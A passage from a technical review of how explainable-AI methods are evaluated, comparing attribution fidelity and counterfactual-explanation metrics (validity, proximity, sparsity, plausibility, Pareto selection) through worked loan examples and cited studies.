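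The choice would affect our invented loan applicant. Her main weakness was income when the reference was the average applicant, but savings when it was the borderline applicant. A notice with only one reason would therefore direct her to a different problem depending on the reference.

The purpose helps less when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four weaknesses. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

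| Factor | Shapley share | Drop in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for her use of credit, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

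Ranking factors by the last column isn't a general solution either. A model might add a penalty when at least one of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice, although together they cause the whole penalty. The two substitutes in the three-feature model raise the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues leave it unresolved, and also leave open how to judge each comparison and how to combine them.

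The example supports their view that purpose can narrow the choice of metric, since it gives a good reason to prefer one reference over another. It also shows that much work remains even with a statute, an official interpretation and a detailed proposal from a bank. A regulator could decide the rest, but the resulting protocol would be for lending notices and might not suit a doctor or an engineer.

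Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics they analysed share one standard of accuracy and differ in the details. Their selection partly guarantees this, because they included only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's output on altered inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation should describe the computation inside the model disagrees about the standard itself.

The argument also concerns only the definition of fidelity. Researchers could still agree on datasets, models, preprocessing and a rule for reporting failures, and require each study to state which claim it tests. This would remove many of the differences that make current results impossible to compare, though it would not produce a single winner.

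### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt and colleagues add an objection about motives. An engineer who explains a model to a colleague wants the explanation to be useful, but a bank that explains a refusal may mainly want to give the applicant no grounds for complaint. If many explanations are defensible, the bank can choose the one that suits it without saying anything false.

The bank controls the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. The choice of model is the hardest to police. In one experiment on a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP explained the same prediction differently for each. A bank could choose between two such models partly based on the explanations they produce, and an outsider would struggle to show that the choice was improper.

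An outsider also cannot rely on an explanation looking suspicious. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier to 96% accuracy on a breast-cancer dataset and another of the same kind on random labels. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

The bank's influence over its explanations is arguably a reason to have a protocol. If the law fixed the method, the settings and the reference data, the bank would control only the model. The prescribed method would have to be reasonable and the same for everyone, like an accounting rule, but it wouldn't have to be the only correct one. The bank could still influence the explanations by changing how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Many explanation methods use such inputs, and the change wouldn't affect any real applicant.

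Bordt and colleagues think an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. She needs to query the model even to check whether the explanations match it, and with that access she can test directly whether the model treats groups of applicants differently. This is a strong argument about audits, though Bordt and colleagues concede that more research is needed on what such queries can establish. It is less convincing for the applicant, who usually can't query the model and wants to know about her own case.

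The objection is also weaker against a research protocol. Bordt and colleagues accept that these explanations can help with debugging and scientific discovery, where everyone wants the same thing. A benchmark could compare methods for those purposes, but a good score would not show that a bank's explanation can be trusted in a dispute.

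## Which attribution metrics carry over to counterfactuals?

When Moreira and colleagues linked attributions to counterfactuals, they named fidelity and stability as metrics that researchers use for attributions. Both have counterparts for counterfactuals, but the difficulties differ from those with attributions. It is easy to check whether a counterfactual is true of the model but much harder to decide whether it is a good explanation.

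### Validity instead of fidelity

LIME's linear model can make different predictions from the model it explains, so an evaluator can measure how much their predictions differ. A counterfactual implies only one prediction, that the model will give the changed input the desired outcome, and one query can check it. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that valid counterfactuals therefore always have full fidelity, if fidelity means agreement with the model's predictions.

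This makes validity a poor way to compare methods. Many algorithms query the model as they search and stop once the prediction changes, so nearly everything they return is valid. They differ more in how often they find a counterfactual at all. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) used Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, which steers the search towards typical examples of the desired class. The method produced valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in an obesity dataset and 25 of 60 people in a heart-disease dataset, less than half in each case.

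Failed searches can lower either validity or coverage, depending on what the program returns. The mushroom result is 46% validity and 100% coverage if the program returns its last attempt, but 100% validity and 46% coverage if it returns nothing. A protocol could avoid this ambiguity by measuring the share of all inputs that receive a valid counterfactual.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, writes that counterfactuals have no single recommended measure beyond the validity check, whereas other explanations have fidelity. This overstates how settled fidelity is, since its versions often conflict. But it is fair about validity, which is a minimum requirement and gives little basis for choosing between two valid counterfactuals.

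### Are counterfactuals always faithful?

Moreira and colleagues wrote that a counterfactual explanation is "always faithful" to its model. They contrasted it with LIME and SHAP, which estimate feature weights from altered copies of the input, a sampling step that can distort the weights. A counterfactual search instead follows the model's own decisions until it reaches the desired outcome. They also used this faithfulness to explain why their distance scores changed little between a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network. That inference is weak, because faithful explanations of different models should differ wherever the models do.

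The statement is true in a narrow sense. The bank's model would approve our applicant if she earned 36,000, but this describes the model at only a single point. Someone who saw only the income counterfactual wouldn't learn that savings count, let alone that a thousand in savings counts twice as much as a thousand in income.

Altmeyer and colleagues used images to demonstrate the problem. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and used three algorithms to turn the same 9 into a 7. Wachter and colleagues' method changed the image so little that it still looked like the original 9. A second algorithm, which searches for inputs the model classifies with high confidence, produced what looked like an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model misclassify it. The third, REVISE, searches using a separate generative model trained on the data, and its result looked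 much more like a real 7.

The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7, so all three have full fidelity. But they suggest very different answers to which features the network associates with a 7. The most convincing image isn't necessarily the most faithful, because its appearance depends partly on the generative model.

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposed a further requirement, that a counterfactual be justified. This means that a continuous path, along which the prediction never changes, connects it to a real training example that the model correctly assigns to the same class. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a random forest that approves people with about 2,000 in savings who earn between 30,400 and 30,600, although it refuses everyone around them and no past borrower fits that description. The nearest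 counterfactual for our applicant is then an income of 30,400. It is valid but unjustified, because every path to a real approved borrower passes through refusals.

To find out how common such pockets are, Laugel and colleagues measured the distance from each test input to the nearest correctly classified example of another class. They sampled many points within that distance, kept those the model assigned to the other class, and linked nearby points. If no chain of links reached a real example, even after they widened the search, they counted the points as unjustified. Across five combinations of data and model, between 29% and 81% of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure came from a dataset on reoffending, where on average 27% of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified.

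Laugel and colleagues tested three existing algorithms on the riskiest inputs, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63 and 100% of the counterfactuals the algorithms returned were justified, and on the reoffending data the share was at least 94%. The problem also depends on the model. A logistic regression can't have pockets of unjustified counterfactuals, so a benchmark that used only that model would never detect them.

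An unjustified counterfactual still describes the model correctly, and an engineer would want to know about the pocket. But for an applicant, it is advice based on an accident of training that may disappear when the bank retrains its model. The justification requirement therefore tests whether real data support what the model does, which is not quite the same as testing fidelity.

Altmeyer and colleagues tried to define faithfulness for counterfactuals without relying on real data. They ask whether a counterfactual fits what the model itself has learned about the desired class. The evaluator starts with random inputs and repeatedly adjusts them, with some noise, towards a higher score for that class. Unfaithfulness is then the average distance between the counterfactual x′ and the n inputs x̂ᵢ generated in this way:

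unfaithfulness = (1/n) · Σ dist(x′, x̂ᵢ)

They also measured implausibility as a counterfactual's average distance from real examples of the target class. Implausibility and unfaithfulness can rank methods differently. For one set of neural networks trained on California housing data, REVISE had the lower implausibility, 0.58 against 1.94 for ECCCo, the team's own algorithm, but ECCCo had the lower unfaithfulness, 3.69 against 3.96.

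Part of ECCCo's lead comes from its search using the same model score that guides the generation of the comparison inputs. The metric also requires a choice of distance, and it needs access to the model's gradients, so it can't be used with decision trees. It distinguishes between methods that score equally on validity, but someone has to decide what the explanation should be faithful to, which is the same problem that made fidelity hard to standardise for attributions.

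### Stability and diversity

Moreira and colleagues measure the stability of a counterfactual algorithm by running it twice in a row on the same input, scoring 1 if it returns the same counterfactual and 0 if it doesn't. When LIME gives two different attributions for the same refusal, the difference is sampling noise. But if a counterfactual algorithm suggests a higher income on the first run and higher savings on the second, both can be correct.

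Some algorithms, such as DiCE, deliberately search for a set of counterfactuals that differ from one another. This is useful because an applicant who can't raise her income may be able to save more. Moreira and colleagues note that algorithms designed for diversity will do worse on stability, and vice versa.

Counterfactuals can be both diverse and stable, as when an algorithm returns the same three options every time. The two goals conflict when the variety comes from chance. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) obtained several counterfactuals from Wachter's method by restarting the search with new random seeds. If every restart had found the same counterfactual, the method would have been stable but would have offered only one option. A protocol could compare whole sets of counterfactuals across runs, but it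 would have to define when two sets count as the same.

Different algorithms also disagree with one another. In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023) measured how much. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular datasets, then explained both models' predictions for 200 test cases per dataset. They used ten counterfactual algorithms, four of them variants of one called NICE, as well as SHAP and Anchors, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule. This produced 192,000 explanations. They compared only which features each explanation included, not how much it changed them.

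One case from the Adult dataset is a 26-year-old widow whose predicted income is below $50,000. One algorithm found no counterfactual for her. Two variants of NICE changed only her capital gains, from 0 to 8,614. DiCE raised her capital gains to 28,533 and her age to 50. The prototype method changed ten of the 14 features, including her sex, her education and her native country. Together, the algorithms changed every feature except capital losses.

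The averages over all datasets were as follows:

| | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Features that at least one counterfactual leaves out | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Features that at least one counterfactual changes | 62.1% | 63.3% |

A bank that could choose among all ten algorithms could therefore keep almost any feature, such as race, out of its explanation. But the high figure in the first row is less surprising than it looks, because a single counterfactual that changes only one of 14 features already leaves out 93% of them.

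The second row is more informative about disagreement. Its values ranged from about 20% to 100% across datasets but hardly differed between the two kinds of model. With random forests, the six algorithms that aim for plausibility together changed 57.5% of the features, and the four that aim only for small changes together changed 37.4%. This doesn't show that the first group disagrees more, because it has more algorithms and each one changes more features.

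Brughmans and colleagues also compared the algorithms in pairs. With random forests, 71% of the features that DiCE changed were left unchanged by SEDC. Even between two variants of NICE, 17% of the features that the proximity variant changed were left unchanged by the sparsity variant.

Disagreement between counterfactual explanations of the same prediction doesn't mean that any of them is wrong, since each set of changes alters the prediction. A benchmark therefore can't treat a counterfactual as a mistake just because it differs from the others, as it may be the only one that the person receiving the explanation can act on.

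### Scoring counterfactuals with SHAP

Fidelity and stability have counterparts that researchers can compute without any attributions. Completeness does not. Liedeker and colleagues used it as one of seven metrics in their study of whether computed scores match people's ratings, and it is the only one of the seven that needs an attribution method. It measures how much of the SHAP importance falls on features that the counterfactual changes:

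completeness = Σ |φᵢ| over the top k features that the counterfactual changes / Σ |φᵢ| over all top k features

Here φᵢ is the SHAP attribution of feature i for the original input, and the top k features are those with the largest absolute attributions. Liedeker and colleagues set k to 5. A higher score means the counterfactual changes features that are important according to SHAP.

The loan example has two features, so k is 2. SHAP's attributions for income and savings are −10 and −6 if the reference is the average applicant, and −2 and −4 if it is the borderline applicant. The table shows scores for the three counterfactuals from the start of the report, all of which reach exactly 40 points.

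| Counterfactual | Completeness, average reference | Completeness, borderline reference |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 36,000 | 10/16 = 0.625 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Savings of 5,000 | 6/16 = 0.375 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Income of 31,200 and savings of 4,400 | 1 | 1 |

The income change scores higher than the savings change with one reference and lower with the other, although the model and the counterfactuals are the same. The third counterfactual scores 1 with both references, as would any counterfactual that changes all the top features, so completeness tends to conflict with sparsity.

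The score also depends on whether SHAP explains the model's score or the decision based on it. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe a system with three on/off features that acts when its score is at least 1:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

With all three features on, the score is 22, and SHAP attributes 6 to A₁, 6 to A₂ and 10 to A₃. But A₃ has no effect on the decision. Turning it off leaves a score of 2, which is still enough for the same decision. The only way to reverse the decision without unnecessary changes is to turn off both A₁ and A₂.

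If k is 3, this counterfactual has a completeness of 12/22, or about 0.55. If k is 1, its completeness is 0, because the top feature is A₃. If the evaluator applies SHAP to the decision instead, the attributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and completeness is 1 for either k. The only possible counterfactual can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on these choices.

Explaining the decision doesn't fully solve the problem. Fernández-Loría and colleagues replace the score with A₁·A₂ and keep the threshold at 1. SHAP's attributions for the decision are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but now turning off either A₁ or A₂ is enough. Completeness is 0.5 for a counterfactual that turns off only A₁ and 1 for one that needlessly turns off both. Systems that require different changes can have the same attributions, so attributions can't determine which counterfactual is right.

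Trained models show a similar mismatch. Mothilal and colleagues counted how often DiCE changed each feature in the German Credit dataset. In 98% of test cases, the two features it changed most had average LIME ranks of 13th and 18th out of 20. The correlation between DiCE's counts and the importance scores from LIME or SHAP was always below 0.25. DiCE's emphasis on variety probably explains part of this, since Wachter's method agreed better with both LIME and SHAP. But Brughmans and colleagues found a mismatch even for the NICE variant designed for proximity. With random forests, 82% of the features it changed were outside SHAP's top seven. Valid counterfactuals may therefore often have low completeness, so a low score alone is not evidence of a fault.

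There is also a theoretical reason to doubt evaluations of counterfactuals that use SHAP. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how even moderately flexible models behave. The result covers recourse, the task of finding changes that would reverse an unwanted decision. According to the paper, querying the model many times can work better once the task is clearly defined. A counterfactual search already queries the model, so the completeness metric evaluates its results with a less direct method, SHAP.

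### What agreement on attributions would change

If researchers agreed on one attribution method, one reference and one set of fidelity and stability tests, different teams would compute the same completeness for the same counterfactual, although the metric would still favour needless changes. They could also reuse the attribution protocol's datasets, models and preprocessing. Only the second benefit would be large, because so few counterfactual metrics depend on attributions.

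Attribution and counterfactual explanations would both still lack ground truth. Counterfactuals are easier to check in one respect, because querying the model can rule out false ones.

Mothilal and colleagues used counterfactuals to test attributions. They let an algorithm change only one highly ranked feature and counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it could find. For German Credit, changing any one of the top three LIME or SHAP features yielded less than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often less than 30%. Changing the other 17 features together yielded almost all of them. Seventeen features offer more options than one, but even changing all of the top three together did not always work. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) likewise reports that many common explanation methods do not reliably identify the features that are necessary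 or sufficient for a prediction.

This test has the same weakness as completeness, in reverse, because an attribution's score depends on the counterfactual algorithm. Mothilal and colleagues also held a top feature fixed and let the algorithm change the rest. If it found few counterfactuals, they took this as a sign that the feature was sufficient for the prediction. On a loan dataset, top features looked more sufficient with Wachter's method than with DiCE. Part of this difference came from the search rather than the features, because Wachter's method struggled to find several distinct counterfactuals for the same person.

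The remaining difficulties are specific to counterfactuals. A search for a counterfactual can return nothing, which rarely happens with an attribution method. When it succeeds, it may find one of many correct answers, and the best one depends on what the person can change. Evaluators also disagree about whether a counterfactual should resemble real people or reveal the model's quirks. Moreira and colleagues are right that the lack of a standard makes a counterfactual benchmark harder to build, but it accounts for only a small part of the difficulty.

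## Why do counterfactual metrics pick different winners?

When several counterfactuals for the same person are all valid, an evaluator has to rank them by other criteria, usually proximity, sparsity, actionability, diversity, robustness and plausibility. These criteria often conflict, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that each may also have several definitions or implementations. An evaluator can therefore change the winner by switching to another criterion or to another formula for the same one.

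### Two options for the refused applicant

In their standard forms, the four distances that Moreira and colleagues used to measure proximity are:

L1 = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|

L2 = √( Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² )

L1 / MAD = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

Mahalanobis = √( (x − x′)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x′) )

Here V is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Moreira and colleagues print L2 as a sum of √(xⱼ² − x′ⱼ²). This is presumably a misprint, because the square root is not a real number when a feature increases, as income does in most loan advice.

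Suppose the refused applicant, who earns 30,000 and has savings of 2,000, tries a second bank. Its model gives one point for every 1,000 of income and four for every 1,000 of savings, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 44 points. She has 38. Option A raises her income by 6,000. Option B raises her income by 2,000 and her savings by 1,000. Both options bring her to 44 points, so both are valid.

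Before adding up changes in different features, the evaluator has to put them on a common scale. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) mentions dividing each change by the feature's range or by its median absolute deviation (MAD). In this bank's records, the ranges are 100,000 for income and 10,000 for savings, and the MADs are 8,000 and 4,000.

| L1 distance, scaled by | Option A | Option B | Closer |
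|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.06 | 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 | A |
| MAD | 0.75 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | B |

The winner changes even though both scores are L1 distances that measure "proximity". A few very high incomes stretch the range of income, so any ordinary raise looks small when divided by it. They hardly affect the MAD, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues preferred it. But *MCCE* (2021) scales by range and labels the result L1, so readers can't assume that two columns headed "L1" measure the same thing.

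The Mahalanobis distance also depends on correlations. Suppose the standard deviations are 24,000 for income and 4,000 for savings. If the two are uncorrelated, A is slightly closer, at 0.250 versus 0.264 for B. If their correlation is 0.5, B is closer, at 0.255 versus 0.289 for A, because people with higher incomes then tend to have more savings, so an increase in income alone is more unusual.

Some distances measure effort even less well. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2025) uses a cosine distance, which compares the proportions between features and ignores their overall size. If both scales start at zero, doubling the applicant's income and savings gives a distance of 0.

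Researchers must also choose how to average over people. *FOCUS* (2019) compares its method with a baseline by mean distance, by the mean ratio of the two distances, and by how often its counterfactual is the closer one. The mean ratio can mislead. Suppose one method finds counterfactuals for two applicants at distances of 0.1 and 2, and another finds them at 0.2 and 1. Dividing the first method's distances by the second's gives ratios of 0.5 and 2, with a mean of 1.25, so the first method appears 25% farther away on average. Dividing the second's by the first's also gives a mean of 1.25, so the second method then appears 25% farther away.

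### Fewer changes or smaller ones

Sparsity counts the features that differ:

sparsity = Σ 1[xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ]

Option A changes one feature and B changes two, so A scores better on sparsity even when B scores better on MAD-scaled distance. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) draws a similar distinction between search algorithms that minimise the number of changes and those that minimise total distance, and notes that their explanations may differ.

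Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, minimise the sum of the L1 distance and λ times the number of changed features. With MAD scaling, A scores 0.75 + λ and B scores 0.50 + 2λ, so A has the lower score and wins whenever λ is above 0.25. They argue that people can attend to only a few features at a time, which may justify a larger total change. How much larger the change can be depends on the person, and no dataset of past loans contains that information.

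### Actionability, diversity and robustness

An evaluator can measure actionability as the share of counterfactuals that change no forbidden feature, but someone has to decide which features are forbidden. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, made a separate list for each dataset. They froze race, sex and native country in Adult, but they froze age only in COMPAS, so a counterfactual that changes only age would pass in Adult and fail in COMPAS. Virgolin and Fracaros also restrict the direction of change, so that age can rise but not fall.

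Diversity applies to a set of counterfactuals. Bobek and colleagues follow DiCE in using a determinant:

diversity = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j)

For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the diversity score equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. With straight-line distance, the set containing A and B scores 0.19 if the evaluator scales features by range and 0.59 if the evaluator scales them by MAD, so diversity, like proximity, depends on the choice of scaling.

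Robustness concerns whether a counterfactual still works if something turns out slightly differently. Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, defines it as a probability:

robustness = P( the model still gives x′ + δ the desired outcome )

Here δ is random noise. Options A and B both exactly meet the bank's threshold, so if the applicant's income is as likely to fall short of the target as to exceed it, each fails half the time. Option C, an income of 38,000 with unchanged savings, scores two points above the threshold. If the error in income follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2,000, C works 84% of the time. But C is farther from her current situation than A under any of the scalings above, so it ranks above A on robustness and below A on proximity.

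Virgolin and Fracaros illustrate the same conflict with a heart patient who could treat high blood pressure, a vitamin deficiency or both. Treating the deficiency is the smallest change, but normal fluctuations in the body could put the patient back in the high-risk group.

Researchers differ on what to vary when testing the robustness of counterfactuals, as they do when testing the stability of attributions. *CONFEX* (2025) uses "sensitivity" for small changes to the original input and "stability" for small changes to the counterfactual. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) is about changes to the model.

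### One word, several kinds of plausibility

Moreira and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it leaves immutable features such as religion and gender unchanged, which is close to what others call actionability. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark, instead uses "plausibility" for how well a counterfactual fits the distribution of real data.

A counterfactual can be plausible in one sense and implausible in the other. Suppose a bank refuses a woman, and an algorithm generates the counterfactual that the bank would have approved a man with her finances. This is implausible in the first sense because it changes her gender, but plausible in the second if the records contain many such men. Option A leaves her gender unchanged, but it could still be implausible in the second sense if hardly anyone who earns 36,000 has only 2,000 in savings.

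Researchers who agree that plausibility means resembling real data still measure it differently:

| Measure | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | average of dist(x′, xᵢ) over the k nearest training examples | Low |
| Distance to the target class | average of dist(x′, x) over the training examples of that class | Low |
| Estimated density | log p(x′), given the desired class | High |
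| Local outlier factor | +1 for an ordinary point, −1 for an outlier | High |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖² | Low |

Liedeker and colleagues average over the five nearest training examples. Furman and colleagues estimate density with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns how probable each combination of feature values is. The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. *CONFEX* reports only the +1 or −1, which can't rank two counterfactuals that both pass. In the last formula, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress examples and restore them. It restores unfamiliar inputs badly, so *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) treats a large error as a sign of implausibility.

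Even the two distance measures can give different results. Suppose half of the approved borrowers have savings of 2,000 and the other half have 10,000. A counterfactual with savings of 6,000 is 4,000 away from every one of them. A counterfactual with savings of 2,000 matches half of them exactly and is 8,000 from the rest, so its average distance is also 4,000. The distance to the target class is the same for both, but the distance to the nearest neighbours is 4,000 for the first and 0 for the second.

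Other definitions of plausibility don't measure distance or density. Bobek and colleagues draw a graph of how features depend on one another and penalise counterfactuals that break those relationships. Virgolin and Fracaros use "plausibility constraints" for limits on what a person can change. "Feasibility" also has more than one meaning. Moreira and colleagues use it for changes that are useful and practical, while Stępka and colleagues use it for the distance to nearest neighbours.

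### Do plausibility metrics agree on images?

In *Does Target Class Matter?* (2026), Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested whether plausibility metrics agree in practice. They ran five counterfactual algorithms on nine neural networks, using CIFAR-10 and the MNIST set of handwritten digits.

One metric, IM1, uses autoencoders trained on single classes. A low score means that the autoencoder for the target class restores the counterfactual better than the one for the original class. Another is the average distance to the target class. Kareem and colleagues call it "implausibility" but compute it with a measure of image similarity, so a higher score is better despite the name. They also proposed Moran's I, which geographers use to test whether nearby places have similar values:

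I = (n / W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i, x̄ is the average over all n pixels, wᵢⱼ is 1 for adjacent pixels and 0 for others, and W is the sum of these weights. The result is close to 1 for an image with smooth regions, 0 for random noise and −1 for a checkerboard. These are the averages for valid counterfactuals on MNIST:

| Algorithm | IM1 (lower is better) | Similarity to target class (higher is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
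|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype method | **1.08** | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Search based on Wachter's method | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| PIECE | 3.03 | **0.57** | **0.70** |
| C-Min-Edit | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 3.46 | **0.57** | **0.70** |

The prototype method came first on IM1 and last on the other two. The same happened on CIFAR-10.

Kareem and colleagues also compared the scores of individual counterfactuals. If IM1 and similarity to the target class measured the same thing, they would have a strong negative rank correlation, because IM1 should be low and similarity high. The correlation was 0.014 on MNIST and −0.066 on CIFAR-10. Moran's I correlated slightly better with similarity, at 0.262 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, but Kareem and colleagues found that this correlation seemed limited to the prototype method, which scores badly on both.

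The result doesn't show which metric is right, and each has weaknesses. IM1 varied so much between images that a few extreme scores may have determined the averages. Moran's I rewards smoothness, so an image that has barely changed can score well because the original was smooth. It also relies on neighbouring pixels, so it doesn't work on tabular data. The low correlations are still strong evidence that a study that used only one of these metrics could have found a different winner with another.

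### Winning on one's own criteria

The prototype method does well on IM1, possibly because Van Looveren and Klaise proposed both and designed both to use autoencoders. A method that searches for images an autoencoder can restore has an advantage when the metric also uses autoencoders.

Stefanowski describes this as a general pattern in counterfactual research. Developers design a method to satisfy particular measures, often by writing them into its loss function, the quantity the search minimises. The paper introducing the method then generally shows that it beats earlier ones on selected metrics.

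DANCE, the method that Bobek and colleagues developed, is a clear example. It minimises a validity term plus

λ · (diversity penalty + proximity penalty + sparsity penalty + plausibility penalty)

They then tested DANCE on 140 datasets, using the same equations as metrics. It was significantly better than the other methods on plausibility and sparsity. For plausibility, they learned a graph of feature relationships from each dataset. DANCE used this graph during its search, but the other methods were not designed to follow it.

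These wins show that DANCE's search works. That is not trivial, since DANCE also optimises diversity but lost on it to Wachter's method, which does not aim for diversity and got its variety from repeated runs. The wins don't show that the graph captures what makes advice realistic. Developers of classifiers also train on a loss that resembles the test metric, but they have labels to test against. Without labels, evaluating counterfactuals can amount to checking only whether the search optimised what it was designed to optimise.

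Methods with unusual goals have the opposite problem. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds counterfactuals around the model's uncertainty and reports that they are hard to evaluate because many of the usual metrics depend on distance. A low score might mean that such a method is bad, or only that it was designed for a different goal.

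A shared benchmark prevents authors from choosing metrics to suit a new method, but its fixed metrics can still favour some methods. In *CEL*, the algorithm PPCEF searches for counterfactuals using a normalising flow. The benchmark also scores plausibility with a flow, so PPCEF's high density scores are expected. Two of the benchmark's authors helped to develop PPCEF, and the benchmark uses this kind of flow because the PPCEF paper found it superior. This doesn't make the scores wrong, but adding a second plausibility metric that no competing method optimises would make the test fairer.

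### Comparing without a single score

Bobek and colleagues combine conflicting criteria by plotting each method's ranks on a spider chart and comparing the areas, but they acknowledge that the area depends on the order of the axes. If a method ranks first on two of four criteria and third on the other two, its area is 0.89 when the first places are on adjacent axes and 0.67 when they are on opposite axes.

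Stępka and colleagues first compare counterfactuals without weighting the criteria. One counterfactual dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of counterfactuals that no other candidate dominates.

If the refused applicant's options are compared on sparsity and distance scaled by range, A dominates both B and C and is the only option on the front. If the evaluator scales distance by MAD instead, B joins A on the front, because B is then closer than A but changes more features. C joins them if robustness is added as a third criterion. An evaluator can therefore use the front to eliminate bad options without deciding which criterion matters most, but must first choose the criteria and their formulas.

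Stępka and colleagues used nine existing algorithms to generate candidates and compared them on three criteria: proximity, distance to nearest neighbours, and "discriminative power". Discriminative power is the share of nearby training examples to which the model gives the same prediction as the counterfactual. For one 24-year-old man in the Adult dataset, the algorithms produced 82 counterfactuals. Five were invalid and 18 changed his race or native country. Of the remaining 59, only 13 were on the Pareto front.

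To choose one of the 13, they built an ideal point, an imaginary counterfactual with the best value found for each criterion. They rescaled the criteria and selected the real counterfactual closest to that point. The selected counterfactual changed only his capital gains, from 0 to 17,327.

This last step depends on another choice of distance, this time between sets of scores. The invented example below has three counterfactuals on the front, with scores rescaled so that 0 is best.

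| Scores on three criteria | Sum (Manhattan) | Straight line (Euclidean) | Worst score (Chebyshev) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.8 | **0.80** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 0.90 | **0.64** | 0.50 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.78 | **0.45** |

Each distance selects a different counterfactual. With the Manhattan distance, a counterfactual with one very bad score can still be selected if its other scores are good, while the Chebyshev distance favors counterfactuals with no very bad score. Stępka and colleagues acknowledge that their Manhattan version is equivalent to an unweighted sum of the three scores. The method is meant to avoid asking users for their preferences, but this version assumes that they care equally about all three rescaled criteria.

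They tested how much that assumption matters by simulating users with 136 sets of weights. On Adult, the Manhattan version's choices were best for about 85% of possible preferences. More specialised algorithms did better when a user cared almost entirely about one criterion. A compromise may therefore be a reasonable default for an applicant whose preferences are unknown, if these three criteria are the right ones.

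The procedure is less helpful for deciding which algorithm is best. On a lending dataset from the company FICO, four algorithms each led on a different criterion:

- The prototype method found the closest counterfactuals.
- FACE stayed nearest to real data, but only 3% of its results were actionable.
- Wachter's method had the highest discriminative power, but it covered only 49% of cases.
- DiCE changed the fewest features, about two of 23, compared with about 18 for FACE.

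An evaluator could instead count how often each algorithm's counterfactuals reach the Pareto front, but the count depends on how many candidates each algorithm supplies. On the Adult dataset, DiCE supplied 20 candidates per person, and an average of 0.52 candidates per person reached the front. Another algorithm, CEM, supplied one candidate per person and averaged 0.26. DiCE therefore contributed twice as many counterfactuals to the front, even though each CEM candidate was ten times as likely to reach it.

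## What did the benchmark by Moreira and colleagues find?

The paper that connected the lack of a standard for evaluating XAI with counterfactual explanations is a benchmark. Its first version, *Benchmark Evaluation of Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI* (Chou, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022), came out in March 2022 and tested four counterfactual algorithms on five datasets. The team revised the paper that September, with Moreira as first author, and published a larger version in 2024. The results discussed here are from the September version.

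### Four algorithms, but mostly two at a time

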